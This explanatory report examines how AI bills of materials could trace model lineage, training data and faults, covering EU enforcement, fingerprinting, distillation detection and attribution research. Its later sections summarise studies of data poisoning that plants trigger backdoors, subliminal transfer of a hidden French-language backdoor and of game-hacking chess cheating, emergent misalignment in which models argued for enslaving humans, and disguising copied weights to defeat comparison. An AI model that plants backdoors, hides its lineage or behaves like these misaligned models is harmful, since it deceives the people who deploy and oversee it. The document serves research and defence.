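The AI Office could not enforce these duties during their first year. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Office can check whether a developer has filled in the template correctly, but the Commission has ruled out checking whether particular works were in the training data.

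The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission had asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. These companies had not published a training summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright. A company that ignores a request can receive another and then a fine for failing to reply.

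Companies that build on a model can also put pressure on its developer through a complaint channel that the AI Office has opened for them. According to 高, the channel covers inadequate technical documentation, copyright policies and cybersecurity. If the general model in the medical program did not qualify for the open-source exemption, the firm could use the channel to complain that it had received too little information about the training data.

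By early December, no fine for a missing or vague training data summary had become public. The rules' first test came in October and concerned incidents at AI laboratories, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). That month, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported criticism of the pace and resources of enforcement.

The prospect of fines probably persuaded companies to publish summaries. In January, researchers could find none from any of the six best-known developers, and by December all six had published at least one. There is less evidence that the prospect of fines improved their quality. OpenAI dated its summary for GPT-6 Astra nine days after the AI Office sent its first requests, but the AI Accountability Lab gave it a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, the same grades as for GPT-5.2.

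## Model lineage: what developers declare and what can be traced

A model's lineage is the chain of earlier models and datasets used to build it. Few fine-tuned models need a public summary under the AI Act, so outsiders learn about lineage mostly from what developers choose to enter on Hugging Face and from tests researchers run on finished models.

A software dependency entry describes what a product contains. Solr, for example, includes log4j-core unchanged, as a separate file. The medical model does not contain the general model in this way, because fine-tuning altered the weights it started from. Its lineage entry therefore describes how its developer made it.

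### What "derived from" conveys

According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, a developer can name a model's parent in a field called `base_model`. The developer can also state whether the model's relationship to its parent is "finetune", "adapter", "merge" or "quantized". Otherwise, the site infers it. Quantisation stores each weight with less precision, which can shrink a model with 7 billion weights from about 15 gigabytes to between 4 and 5.

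| Method | What happens to the parent's weights | What "derived from X" conveys | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Training can change all of them | The starting point, and so the data behind X | The new data, and how much of X's behaviour survives |
| Adapter | They stay the same, with extra weights alongside | Which model the adapter needs | The new data, and the exact version of X |
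| Merging | The developer combines them with another model's | One parent, or all of them if the entry is a list | The proportions and the method |
| Quantisation | The developer rounds them | Nearly everything about the model | The precision, and any loss of accuracy |
| Distillation | The student need not contain any | Whose answers the student imitated | The questions, the dates and the student's own starting weights |

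An adapter in a separate file is the closest of these to a software component, because its parent model is a dependency. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) points out that an adapter must run with the exact model it was made for, and that its behaviour with any other version is undefined. Hugging Face's field for the parent model takes its name on the site, which does not identify a version.

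Quantisation changes a model least, but it is easy to overlook because people often call the smaller copy by the original's name. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, quantisation's rounding can measurably reduce accuracy on tasks that need precise numbers. That would matter for a program that copies drug doses into summaries.

Hugging Face's four relationships don't include distillation. The developer of the medical model could truthfully enter "finetune" and name the general model, but the larger model that generated the training text would not appear anywhere.

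### Histories that branch and rejoin

Suppose the developer also fine-tunes the general model to draft letters to patients, then merges the two fine-tuned models and quantises the result for the firm's installer. The lineage would be:

```
larger model        wrote              sample summaries
sample summaries    trained            notes summariser
general model       fine-tuned into    notes summariser
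general model       fine-tuned into    letter drafter
notes summariser    merged into        combined model
letter drafter      merged into        combined model
combined model      quantised into     file in the installer
```

The general model reaches the installer by two routes. If a tree gave each model only one parent, the developer would have to leave out either the notes summariser or the letter drafter. Leaving out the notes summariser would also lose the larger model. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a directed acyclic graph, in which a model can have several parents but can never be its own ancestor. The paper's partial map of Hugging Face has about 63,000 models in 28 separate groups, with more than 65,000 links. If every model had at most one parent, the map could have at most about 62,970 links, so at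 least 2,000 of its actual links lead to a second or later parent.

Most programs combine many libraries, and two components often share one, so Cesarano and Monperrus overstate the case when they argue that software is easier to trace because each build step has a single parent. SBOM formats can already record these relationships. The difference is that a shared library remains a separate file, whereas a merged model mixes what it inherited through each parent in the same weights.

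Models that have gone through two or more rounds of derivation still account for only 7 per cent of downloads, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025).

### Predicting missing labels

Many developers name a parent model but do not explain how they changed it. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) tries to fill this gap for 317,133 language models in a January 2025 snapshot of Hugging Face. It gives each model a "fingerprint" made from the tags on the model's page and the names, but not the values, of the settings in its configuration file, which tells the loading software how to lay out the network. The fingerprint does not use the model's weights.

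They then trained a classifier on models whose developers had stated how they made them. On 16,579 models held back for testing, it predicted the method correctly for 83 per cent and the licence for 74 per cent. They used it to label the 167,089 models with no stated method and the 188,976 with no stated licence.

Next, they followed each line of descent and recorded the sequence of methods, counting repeated steps as one. A model that someone fine-tuned twice and then quantised would have the pattern "fine-tuning, quantisation". They did the same for licences.

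| | Declared labels only | With predicted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of descent with known methods | 31,795 | 131,788 |
| Different patterns of methods | 76 | 155 |
| Different patterns of licences | 250 | 419 |
| Licence patterns with a conflict | 87 (34.8%) | 154 (36.8%) |

Of the 155 patterns of methods, 86 did not appear in the declared labels. Another seven patterns disappeared because the predictions showed that they were fragments of longer ones.

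The figure of 86 is probably too high, since one wrong prediction can create a pattern that no developer followed. If errors were independent, both labels in a two-step history would be right only 69 per cent of the time. The fourfold rise in traceable lines of descent is more reliable, because it depends on how many labels were missing and not on whether each prediction was correct. Most of these histories were simple, with fine-tuning alone accounting for 57 per cent of them, up from 39 per cent in the declared data.

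The method also cannot find a parent the developer never named. When a merged model had several parents, Ajibode and colleagues kept only the one with the most downloads, so their data would include only one of the notes summariser and the letter drafter.

The licence result has similar limits. A conflict means that a child model's licence appears to clash with its parent's, most often because the parent's forbids commercial use and the child's allows it. The share of patterns with a conflict hardly changed, but this measure gives a pattern followed by ten thousand models the same weight as one followed by a single model. *AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (2026) counts models and reports compliance risks for 55 per cent of 908,449 models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), an analysis of 1.86 million models, also describes a drift from restrictive commercial licences towards more open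 ones, so the predictions alone are unlikely to explain the clashes. Even so, a predicted licence can only help a company decide which developers to ask, because it does not give anyone permission to use a model.

### Comparing weights

If a developer names no parent model, someone who has the weights can look for one by comparing them with those of other models. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so a fine-tuned model's weights stay close to its parent's, while models that started from different random weights do not have similar weights.

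*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a free tool that reads the same sample of positions from two model files and calculates the cosine similarity between the two lists of numbers. A result of 1 means the lists are proportional, and a result near 0 means they are unrelated. A quantised copy of the model Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. The tool also compares coarser features that survive heavier retraining, such as how the spread of the weights varies from layer to layer. It needs to read only 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte file.

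Bin Adil and Aamir tested the tool on 15 models with well-documented origins, comparing each with eight possible parents. It identified the right parent for all 13 models that had one among the candidates, with no false matches in the other 107 pairs. This is a good result, but the test was small. A tool that missed one parent in five or wrongly matched 2 per cent of pairs could plausibly do as well, and errors at those rates would add up across the nearly three million models on Hugging Face.

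The same samples can reveal the recipe for a merged model. Let *y* be the sampled weights of the merged model, *x*₀ those of the shared ancestor, and *x*₁ and *x*₂ those of the two parents. The tool looks for the proportions *β*₁ and *β*₂ that best fit

*y* − *x*₀ ≈ *β*₁(*x*₁ − *x*₀) + *β*₂(*x*₂ − *x*₀).

The tool has to subtract the ancestor because the parents are almost identical, and a direct fit could not tell them apart. The changes made by each round of fine-tuning are quite different. For one model with a published recipe, the tool recovered the merge proportions to within 0.011. Further fine-tuning after the merge weakens the evidence considerably.

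These tests can fail in several ways:

- The true parent may not be among the candidates. The tool's database covers 37 base models.
- Two versions of a parent may be too similar to separate. One fine-tuned model matched both version 0.1 and version 0.3 of Mistral-7B, which would be a problem if only one of them had a fault.
- Someone may disguise a copy. Reordering a network's internal units changes the position of the weights without changing the model's answers, and this defeats a simple comparison.

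Some methods withstand that kind of disguise. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) reports scores that stayed stable under it and separated fine-tuned, quantised and adapter-merged descendants from independently trained models. But it warns that a score proves neither a model's origin nor wrongdoing.

In a July 2025 dispute described by Bin Adil and Aamir, an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between layer-by-layer measurements of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Unrelated models typically score between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied that its model derived from Alibaba's. The group's analysis then went offline, and no neutral party could repeat it. The correlation was grounds for suspicion, but a buyer could not have safely listed Qwen as Pangu's parent on that basis.

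### Comparing outputs

Many companies keep their weights secret, so an outsider can only ask the model questions and study its answers. *TokenPrint* (2026) tests this method on 32 models with documented relationships. It placed each model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 within a small group of relatives but could not reliably identify the exact parent. Answers also vary with the instructions a seller adds and with later training. *Stemma* (2026) tries to reduce this problem by limiting the model to a fixed set of possible answers.

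Many tests choose the most similar candidate. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) criticises this approach for lacking a statistical guarantee and proposes reporting a set of possible origins instead. A set would suit a bill of materials better, since some candidate will always be the most similar, even when the true parent is not among those tested.

### Distillation through a paid interface

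Distillation is harder to establish than any other kind of descent. Comparing weights cannot reveal it, and neither company has all the evidence. The owner of the teacher model knows who queried it, but only the developer of the student model knows what it did with the answers.

Distillation became the subject of a public dispute in 2026. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It acknowledged that distillation is also a common and legitimate way for developers to make smaller versions of their own models. In July, the US official Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*).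 Researchers replied that there was no evidence for this claim about Moonshot's model Kimi K3 (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

More distillation accusations followed in September. US agencies named six Chinese companies on 8 September (EconoTimes, *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*), and by the end of the month OpenAI had also accused Moonshot (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

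Anthropic's figures are evidence of heavy and possibly coordinated use of Claude, but they don't show how many of the answers any company trained on or how much a particular model gained from them. Signed training records could help settle those questions, but only if the accused company had kept them. Without such records, outsiders have to test the accused company's model.

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, developed one such test. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which has an interest in the answer. They collect answers from several possible teachers and measure how well the student predicts each one. They then make the same measurement on an earlier version of the student, and calculate

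score = (earlier version's error) − (student's error).

Suppose the student's average error is 1.10 on teacher A's answers and 1.05 on teacher B's, while the earlier version's errors were 1.40 and 1.20. The student has improved by 0.30 on A's answers and only 0.15 on B's, so A is the more likely teacher. The student's error is lower on B's answers only because they were easier to predict from the start.

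The researchers distilled 24 small models from three teachers and kept the 19 that improved. The test identified the right teacher for all 19 from four candidates. Using only the student's error, without comparing it to an earlier version's, identified the right teacher for 29 per cent of one teacher's students and none of the other teachers' students. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

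This near-perfect accuracy applies only under favourable conditions. The student must have had one teacher and learned from it in the last stage of training. The tester needs a suitable earlier version and the probabilities that the models assign to each word fragment, which a paid interface may not reveal. The researchers did not test a case in which a large developer mixed several models' answers with its own data midway through training.

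Other methods relax some of these conditions and add others:

| Test | What the tester needs | Result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) | Text answers only | Chose the documented teacher for every DeepSeek-R1 descendant tested | The teacher must be among the candidates |
| Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster* | The teacher's reasoning, and newly trained models for comparison | Detected every distilled model at a 2 per cent significance level | A preliminary study with one teacher |
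| *Watermark Basins* (2026) | A hidden statistical mark in the teacher's answers | Can work through a paid interface | Rewriting the answers or further fine-tuning weakens the evidence |

The medical model is a much easier case than Kimi K3. One larger model wrote all the sample summaries, fine-tuning on them was the last stage, and the firm can download the general model to use as the earlier version. It could therefore run Rawat and colleagues' test on a few likely teachers. But if the larger model's owner had since updated or withdrawn it, the firm might have nothing to compare. Even a clear result would identify the teacher but not show when the developer used it.

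### Tracing a fault with an incomplete graph

If someone finds a serious fault in the general model, an investigator could search Hugging Face for models whose developers declare it as the parent, then for models derived from those. The investigator could also compare weights to look for descendants whose developers declared nothing, and then warn the developers of any models found.

Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, followed declared links in this way, starting with 16,977 models that a security scanner had flagged, for instance because loading the file could run malicious code. Only 136 of these had declared children, but there were 419 children, which had been downloaded 22,963 times in total. Four of the flagged models accounted for about half of the children, so warning the developers who had built on those four would have addressed much of the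 known risk.

Investigators can use a link between models to find those that may have inherited a fault, but they still have to check each one. The scanner had also flagged 43 of the 419 children, but some of the children had never been scanned. One flagged sentiment classifier had 24 children. The developers of four had switched to the safer safetensors format, while the other 20 still used the format that made the parent dangerous, so an investigator would check those 20 first. A fault in a model's behaviour is harder to trace, because further training may weaken it or leave it intact.

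Horwitz and colleagues found that fewer than 30 per cent of models on Hugging Face name a parent, so a model may have a faulty ancestor that the graph does not show. By contrast, if a complete SBOM does not list a component, the product does not contain it.

Even a partial graph would have helped in December 2023, when the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion captioned images. The observatory recommended withdrawing models trained on it where feasible. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, nobody could do this automatically, because no software connected the dataset to the models that descended from it. With declared links, a search for those models could at least have started from Stable Diffusion, which was known to have used the dataset, and followed the links to its descendants.

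An investigator also needs to know which products contain which models. Nguyen and colleagues found flagged models in 5,040 code repositories on GitHub, but only because that code was public. Nobody could find the medical program this way. But if the firm's bill of materials named the general model as an ancestor, the firm could match a warning to its product in minutes, even if it had left every training data entry blank.

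## What a list of components misses in a trained model

If someone reported a fault in the general model, the firm selling the medical program could learn from its bill of materials that its own model was derived from the general one. With Log4j, a match like this led to a repair because programs have separable parts, a full SBOM lists all of them, outsiders report flaws under each part's identifier, and developers can replace a bad part. Trained models fall short on all four counts, to different degrees.

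### Separable parts

Training changes each weight many times. With a fixed step size η, the value of a weight after *n* steps is

*w*ₙ = *w*₀ − η·(*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₙ),

where *w*₀ is its random starting value and each *g* is the rate at which the error on that step's text changes with the weight. The finished file holds only the total. If a weight starts at 0.30 and three batches of text move it by +0.02, −0.05 and +0.01, the file contains 0.28, and countless other histories would have produced the same number.

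Datasets do not have their own regions of the file either. A typical layer of the network is a table of weights. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that each word fragment changes this table by the product of two lists of numbers, one with an entry for each row and the other with an entry for each column. The product changes every cell unless a list contains zeros. The next fragment, which may come from another dataset, changes the same cells again.

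Even a developer who had recorded every update to the model's weights during training could not remove one dataset's contribution by subtracting its updates. Each update depends on the weights at that step, which depend on everything the model processed earlier. Without the dataset, all the later updates would have been different too.

A supporter of dataset entries could reply that people can measure a dataset's influence without being able to cut it out. This is the aim of training-data attribution, in which researchers estimate how much each training document contributed to a particular answer. The exact test is to remove one document, train the model again and compare the answers, but according to *Under the Influence* (2026) this is infeasible for large language models because it takes one retraining per document. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang adapted to deep learning in 2017,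 estimate the result from the finished model:

influence of document *d* on answer *q* ≈ ∇*L*(*q*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*d*).

Here ∇*L*(*d*) describes how training on the document would move the weights, and ∇*L*(*q*) describes which movements would make the answer more or less likely. *H*⁻¹ corrects for the curvature of the training error in each direction. A document gets a high score if training on it moves the weights in a direction that makes the answer more likely.

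Yu and colleagues tested such methods by fine-tuning a model with 4 billion weights on invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value, so they knew which documents had taught the model each answer. When there was one document per fact, a method called TRAK ranked the right document first about 90 per cent of the time. When there were 50 differently worded documents per fact, fewer than 10 per cent of them were in its top 50. A second method, EK-FAC, fell from 70 to 45 per cent. Ordinary keyword search did well throughout, because the invented names appeared in both the questions and the documents. The results are discouraging because real training data repeats most facts many times.

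Part of the problem was the usual measure of error, which multiplies each word fragment's contribution by 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives that fragment. A fragment that the model has learned to predict with 99 per cent confidence therefore counts for only a hundredth as much, even if it contains the fact. Yu and colleagues dropped this factor and counted only the highest-scoring fragments in each document, which raised the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points. However, they tested this on a small model with a limited number of facts added by fine-tuning, and tracing a fault through trillions of words of pretraining data is much harder.

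Removing the documents that most influence a model's behaviour may not do much to change it. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Coalson and colleagues on toxic text from a model with 160 million weights. Removing the 10 per cent of training documents with the most influence on toxicity reduced it by at most 10 per cent. Removing half reduced it by 33 per cent but made the model clearly worse at predicting ordinary text. Coalson and colleagues cut toxicity to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level by instead penalising particular word fragments during training. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several other studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effect of changing the data.

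Datasets are a far coarser unit for attribution than documents, which may already be too coarse. One dataset can contain billions of documents, and Matlin and colleagues warn that adding up the scores of individual documents does not give the effect of the group. Attribution also requires the training data itself. If a developer publishes its data, as some smaller ones do, an outsider could use a dataset entry to find the documents and score them. For most leading models, only the developer could do this.

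The medical firm can still replace the model as a whole by installing a new weights file, much as it would replace a library, and it can do the same with an adapter stored in a separate file. A bill of materials therefore works better for listing models than for listing the datasets used to train them.

### Traits that leave no visible sign in the data

From a complete SBOM, a recipient can conclude that a product contains only the listed components. The equivalent for a model would be to conclude from a complete description of its training data that it has learned nothing beyond what the description covers. Cloud and colleagues (2025) showed that this conclusion can be wrong and called the effect subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure, which starts with two copies of the same model.

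1. The researchers instruct one copy, the teacher, to love a certain animal, such as cats. They then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They discard any reply that contains anything other than numbers in the right format.
3. They fine-tune the other copy, the student, on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student in many different ways what its favourite animal is.

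The student often names the teacher's animal. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which a student trained on about 25,800 lists with the smallest possible adapter named cats 87 per cent of the time. The figure was 3 per cent for a student trained on the same lists with full fine-tuning, in which every weight can change.

A developer could describe these lists accurately and completely in a bill of materials, giving their format, number, licence and hash, and stating truthfully that they contain no personal data. Nothing in the entry or the lists would suggest a connection to cats.

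In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) used the same method to pass on traits more worrying than a harmless fondness for cats. Three of the four researchers also worked on the original study.

| What the teacher had learned | What the student trained on | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| To count letters in a phrase | 11,000 answers to unrelated instructions | 59.8% correct | 27.3% before training |
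| To answer in French if the prompt contains a woman's name | 90,000 number lists | French in 23.5% of such prompts | 0.0% with men's names |
| To cheat at computer chess by hacking the game | 100,000 number lists | Tried to cheat in 58.3% of games | 10.9% before training |

The French example is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. The student had seen neither the trigger nor any French during fine-tuning. But in the French and chess experiments, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next word fragments, which contain more information than the text alone. Someone who trains on a published dataset would normally have only the text.

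The effect can also be fragile. Nief and colleagues trained a student model on lists from a teacher model that favoured wolves, using the model's standard opening instruction. The student named wolves in 50 per cent of its answers with that instruction and 13 per cent without it, compared with 9 per cent before training. They found no effect with full fine-tuning and concluded that subliminal learning was a by-product of adapters. That conclusion now looks too strong. Feng and colleagues found that explicit limits on how far the weights can move, or more lists, can also strengthen the effect. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, produced it in a small model with full fine-tuning. So the same data can be harmless or not depending on the training method, which a list of datasets does not include.

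### Where a lineage entry is more informative

Cloud and colleagues found that a preference passed between models built on the same base but not, for example, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. On that evidence, the useful warning in a bill of materials would be that a model shares a base with the model that wrote its training data. A description of the data would not show this, but a lineage entry could.

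Later experiments support a weaker version of this rule. Tang and colleagues compared many pairs of teacher and student models that differed in controlled ways. They counted a run as successful if the student became more likely than every control student to name the teacher's preferred animal. The control students had trained on lists from a model without that preference.

| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median gain in those runs |
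|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different model families | 14% | 2.5 points |

The first three rows are for Pythia, a family of small research models, and the last is for pairs of Pythia and OLMo models. A shared base is not essential, but it makes a large difference. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), by other researchers, found no transfer between larger models from different families. A Qwen student trained on lists from a cat-loving OLMo teacher named cats 1.2 per cent of the time, compared with 2.0 per cent before training.

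The rule fails when the student learns directly from the teacher's probabilities instead of its text. In that setting, Tang and colleagues saw no consistent advantage for pairs built on the same model, and the preference passed in 26 of 30 pairs built on different models. A company that distils its own models this way therefore can't rely on different base models to prevent the transfer.

To use this evidence, a reader needs to know which model wrote the training data and which base that model came from. OpenAI's training summary for GPT-6 Astra gives the first of these facts for part of its synthetic data. In the medical example, the larger model and the general model came from different companies and probably have different bases, so a hidden trait is unlikely to have passed between them through a few thousand summaries. The missing drug doses are a different kind of problem, because anyone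 who compared the sample summaries with the original notes could see the omission.

The best response to subliminal learning is to examine the student model. The method in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies a hidden trait from the changes fine-tuning made to the weights, without using the training data. The examiner needs a copy of the base model, so a lineage entry identifying that model would help here too.

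### Accurate descriptions that did not predict behaviour

Unlike the data in subliminal learning, which hide something, the data behind emergent misalignment, reported by Betley and colleagues in 2025, are what they appear to be. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) explains that the main dataset consists of 6,000 ordinary programming requests answered with code that contains security holes, which the answers never mention. A control dataset answers the requests with safe code.

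Models fine-tuned on the insecure code also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, and some argued for enslaving humans. The reported rate was about 20 per cent of responses for GPT-4o and about 50 per cent for the newer GPT-4.1. An accurate dataset entry, such as "programming requests with insecure answers", would have led a buyer to expect insecure code, but hardly anyone would have expected harmful answers on other subjects.

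The headline rates overstate how common the problem is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the 20 per cent figure comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected after seeing results. The rate was 6 per cent on the 48 questions Betley and colleagues had registered in advance. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on twelve open models, only two consistently became misaligned, both with more than 200 billion weights.

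That variation makes a description of the data even less useful for predicting the outcome, which also depends on the model. The developer's training method matters too. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on the insecure code. When they used an adapter, 3.4 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3 per cent after full fine-tuning on the same data. Schreiber and Goldstein found that misalignment appeared late in training. In the runs where it appeared, the models had learned an average of 93 per cent of the coding task by the last checkpoint before it did.

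A single added sentence can matter as much. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), researchers put the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in front of every training example and removed it afterwards. The models still learned to write insecure code but were much less likely to misbehave elsewhere. The researchers think that because the instruction accounts for the bad code, training changes the model's general behaviour less. However, *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that models trained this way still misbehaved under some other instructions, including harmless ones.

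Researchers have also caused emergent misalignment with data that few people would consider dangerous. *Inoculation Prompting* reports some emergent misalignment after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained models on human answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment than the most upvoted ones, but both caused some.

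The form of training text can matter more than its subject. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice, after which 17 to 35 per cent of the models' answers were misaligned. They then searched a million web pages for text that strongly activated the internal features behind this behaviour and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those pages did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers another model had written from the same material did. A dataset entry that gave only the subject would be the same for both.

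A list of components can still become useful later, as SBOMs do for ordinary software. An entry for Log4j 2 did not point to a flaw until someone discovered one, and the same can be true of a description of training data. Since 2025, anyone who finds insecure code in the list for a fine-tuned model has had a reason to test the model's general behaviour. That reason is useful even though the evidence is too variable to predict the test's result.

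Developers can also screen data before training on it. Chen and colleagues (2025) found directions in a model's internal activity, called persona vectors, that correspond to traits such as "evil". *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that movement along such a vector during fine-tuning correlates strongly with the trait the model later shows, and that Chen and colleagues proposed measuring training data against the vectors to flag suspicious datasets. According to *Concept Influence* (2026), the vectors can identify data that will cause a particular trait. A bill of materials could record the result of such a check, but running the check requires the dataset and the model, not just their names.

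### Poisoned documents

Outside knowledge is useful only if someone can find a flaw and connect it to an entry, which is difficult when the flaw is a tiny part of a very large dataset. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, measured how much poisoned data an attacker would need. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. They aimed to create a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

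Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough to poison models of every size they tested, although the largest models trained on more than twenty times as much clean data as the smallest. A hundred documents were not enough. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison. For the largest model, the 250 documents came to about 420,000 of 260 billion tokens, or 0.00016 per cent.

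The number 250 may not carry over to a more dangerous backdoor in one of today's leading models, because gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach and those models have many more than 13 billion weights. In a separate experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language. But when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned models to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data.

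A dataset's name does not show whether it contains so small a share of malicious documents. Common Crawl, for example, covers billions of pages from sites that anyone can edit or set up. The European Union's template sets a 3 per cent threshold for naming a public dataset, which is over 18,000 times the share in this experiment, so an attacker could hide the documents in a dataset that the developer does not have to name.

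A hash changes when a file changes, even if the name stays the same, but by itself it gives no more information about the file's contents than the name does. If the file already contained poisoned documents when the developer computed the hash, the hash will still match. It becomes useful when somebody discovers the problem and publishes the hash of the affected release. Even then the match may fail, because developers filter and mix their data before training, and the resulting file has a different hash from the download.

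### Identifiers for flaws in models and datasets

When someone discovers a flaw in a software library, the CVE catalogue gives it a number and lists the affected product and versions. The catalogue and the databases built on it also cover the software that runs AI models. Radanliev, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance*, built a tool that fills in an AI bill of materials and looks up known flaws automatically. They report that 96.2 per cent of its matches were correct. The tool searches by software package identifiers. It also records the model's hash and the source of its training data, but it has no comparable catalogue in which to look these up.

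Flaws in learned behaviour have occasionally received CVE numbers. CVE-2019-20634 covers an email filter from the security company Proofpoint whose visible scores let outsiders build a copy of its machine learning model. However, the entry is for Proofpoint's product, not for a model that other companies might have built into theirs. The AI Vulnerability Database, a volunteer project, publishes numbered reports on failures in particular models and datasets, but its reach is much smaller than that of the CVE catalogue.

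A catalogue for models would need a definition of a flaw. The Log4j flaw was a specific piece of code that a product either contained or didn't, and anyone could reproduce the attack. Drake and Eberstadt's model, however, gave misaligned answers 3.4 per cent of the time on one set of questions. Its entry would have to include the questions, the rate and the instructions given to the model, and somebody would have to decide whether 3.4 per cent was bad enough to count as a flaw. The entry could not automatically cover the model's descendants, because further training might have weakened or hidden the behaviour.

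A catalogue is still worth having, though these are reasons to expect a messier one. A poisoned dataset release or a model with a proven backdoor is specific enough to be given a number and a list of affected versions. The G7's list already has an element for where to look up a system's known vulnerabilities, but at present it mostly leads to information about code.

### Repairing a model

A developer can fix a library by changing a few lines of code and releasing a new version. The closest equivalent for a model is to remove the bad data and train again. Whether this is practical depends on the stage of training.

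Suppose the developer of the medical model fine-tuned it on 4,000 examples of about 1,250 tokens each and went through them twice, for a total of 10 million tokens. If the sample summaries left out drug doses, the developer could correct them and repeat the fine-tuning with little computation, provided that it had kept the examples and the right version of the general model. If the fault was in the general model's pretraining data, the company that made that model might have to process 10 trillion tokens again, which would take roughly a million times as much computation. The medical developer and everyone else who had built on the general model would then have to fine-tune the new version, because their old changes to the weights would no longer fit.

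Unlearning is meant to avoid this expense by adjusting a finished model so that it no longer shows certain knowledge or behaviour, without retraining it from scratch. The evidence that the results last is weak. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2025) fine-tuned models after unlearning on some of the facts they were supposed to have lost, then tested them on other lost facts that could not be inferred from the first set. The models recovered 88 per cent of their original accuracy, so most of the information must still have been in the weights. Matlin and colleagues cite this study and a second one as evidence that suppressed behaviour can return. They also cite a study in which unlearning damaged related knowledge that the model should have kept.

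Attempts to repair behaviour have similar problems. *Knowingly Wrong* reports a finding from *Conditional misalignment* that further fine-tuning on harmless data can hide emergent misalignment from general tests while leaving it intact on prompts that resemble the original training data. A firm that tested such a model after the repair might conclude that the fault had gone. Vetter and colleagues had more success suppressing a single internal feature in a misaligned Gemma 2 model while it ran, which cut misaligned answers to about 1 per cent in all three subject areas. But the features that worked best differed between models, and the feature that most strongly caused misalignment was not always the best one to suppress. When Drake and Eberstadt used a related method during training, steering a model away from the misaligned direction while fine-tuning it on bad medical advice, the rate of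 misaligned answers rose from about 24 to about 50 per cent.

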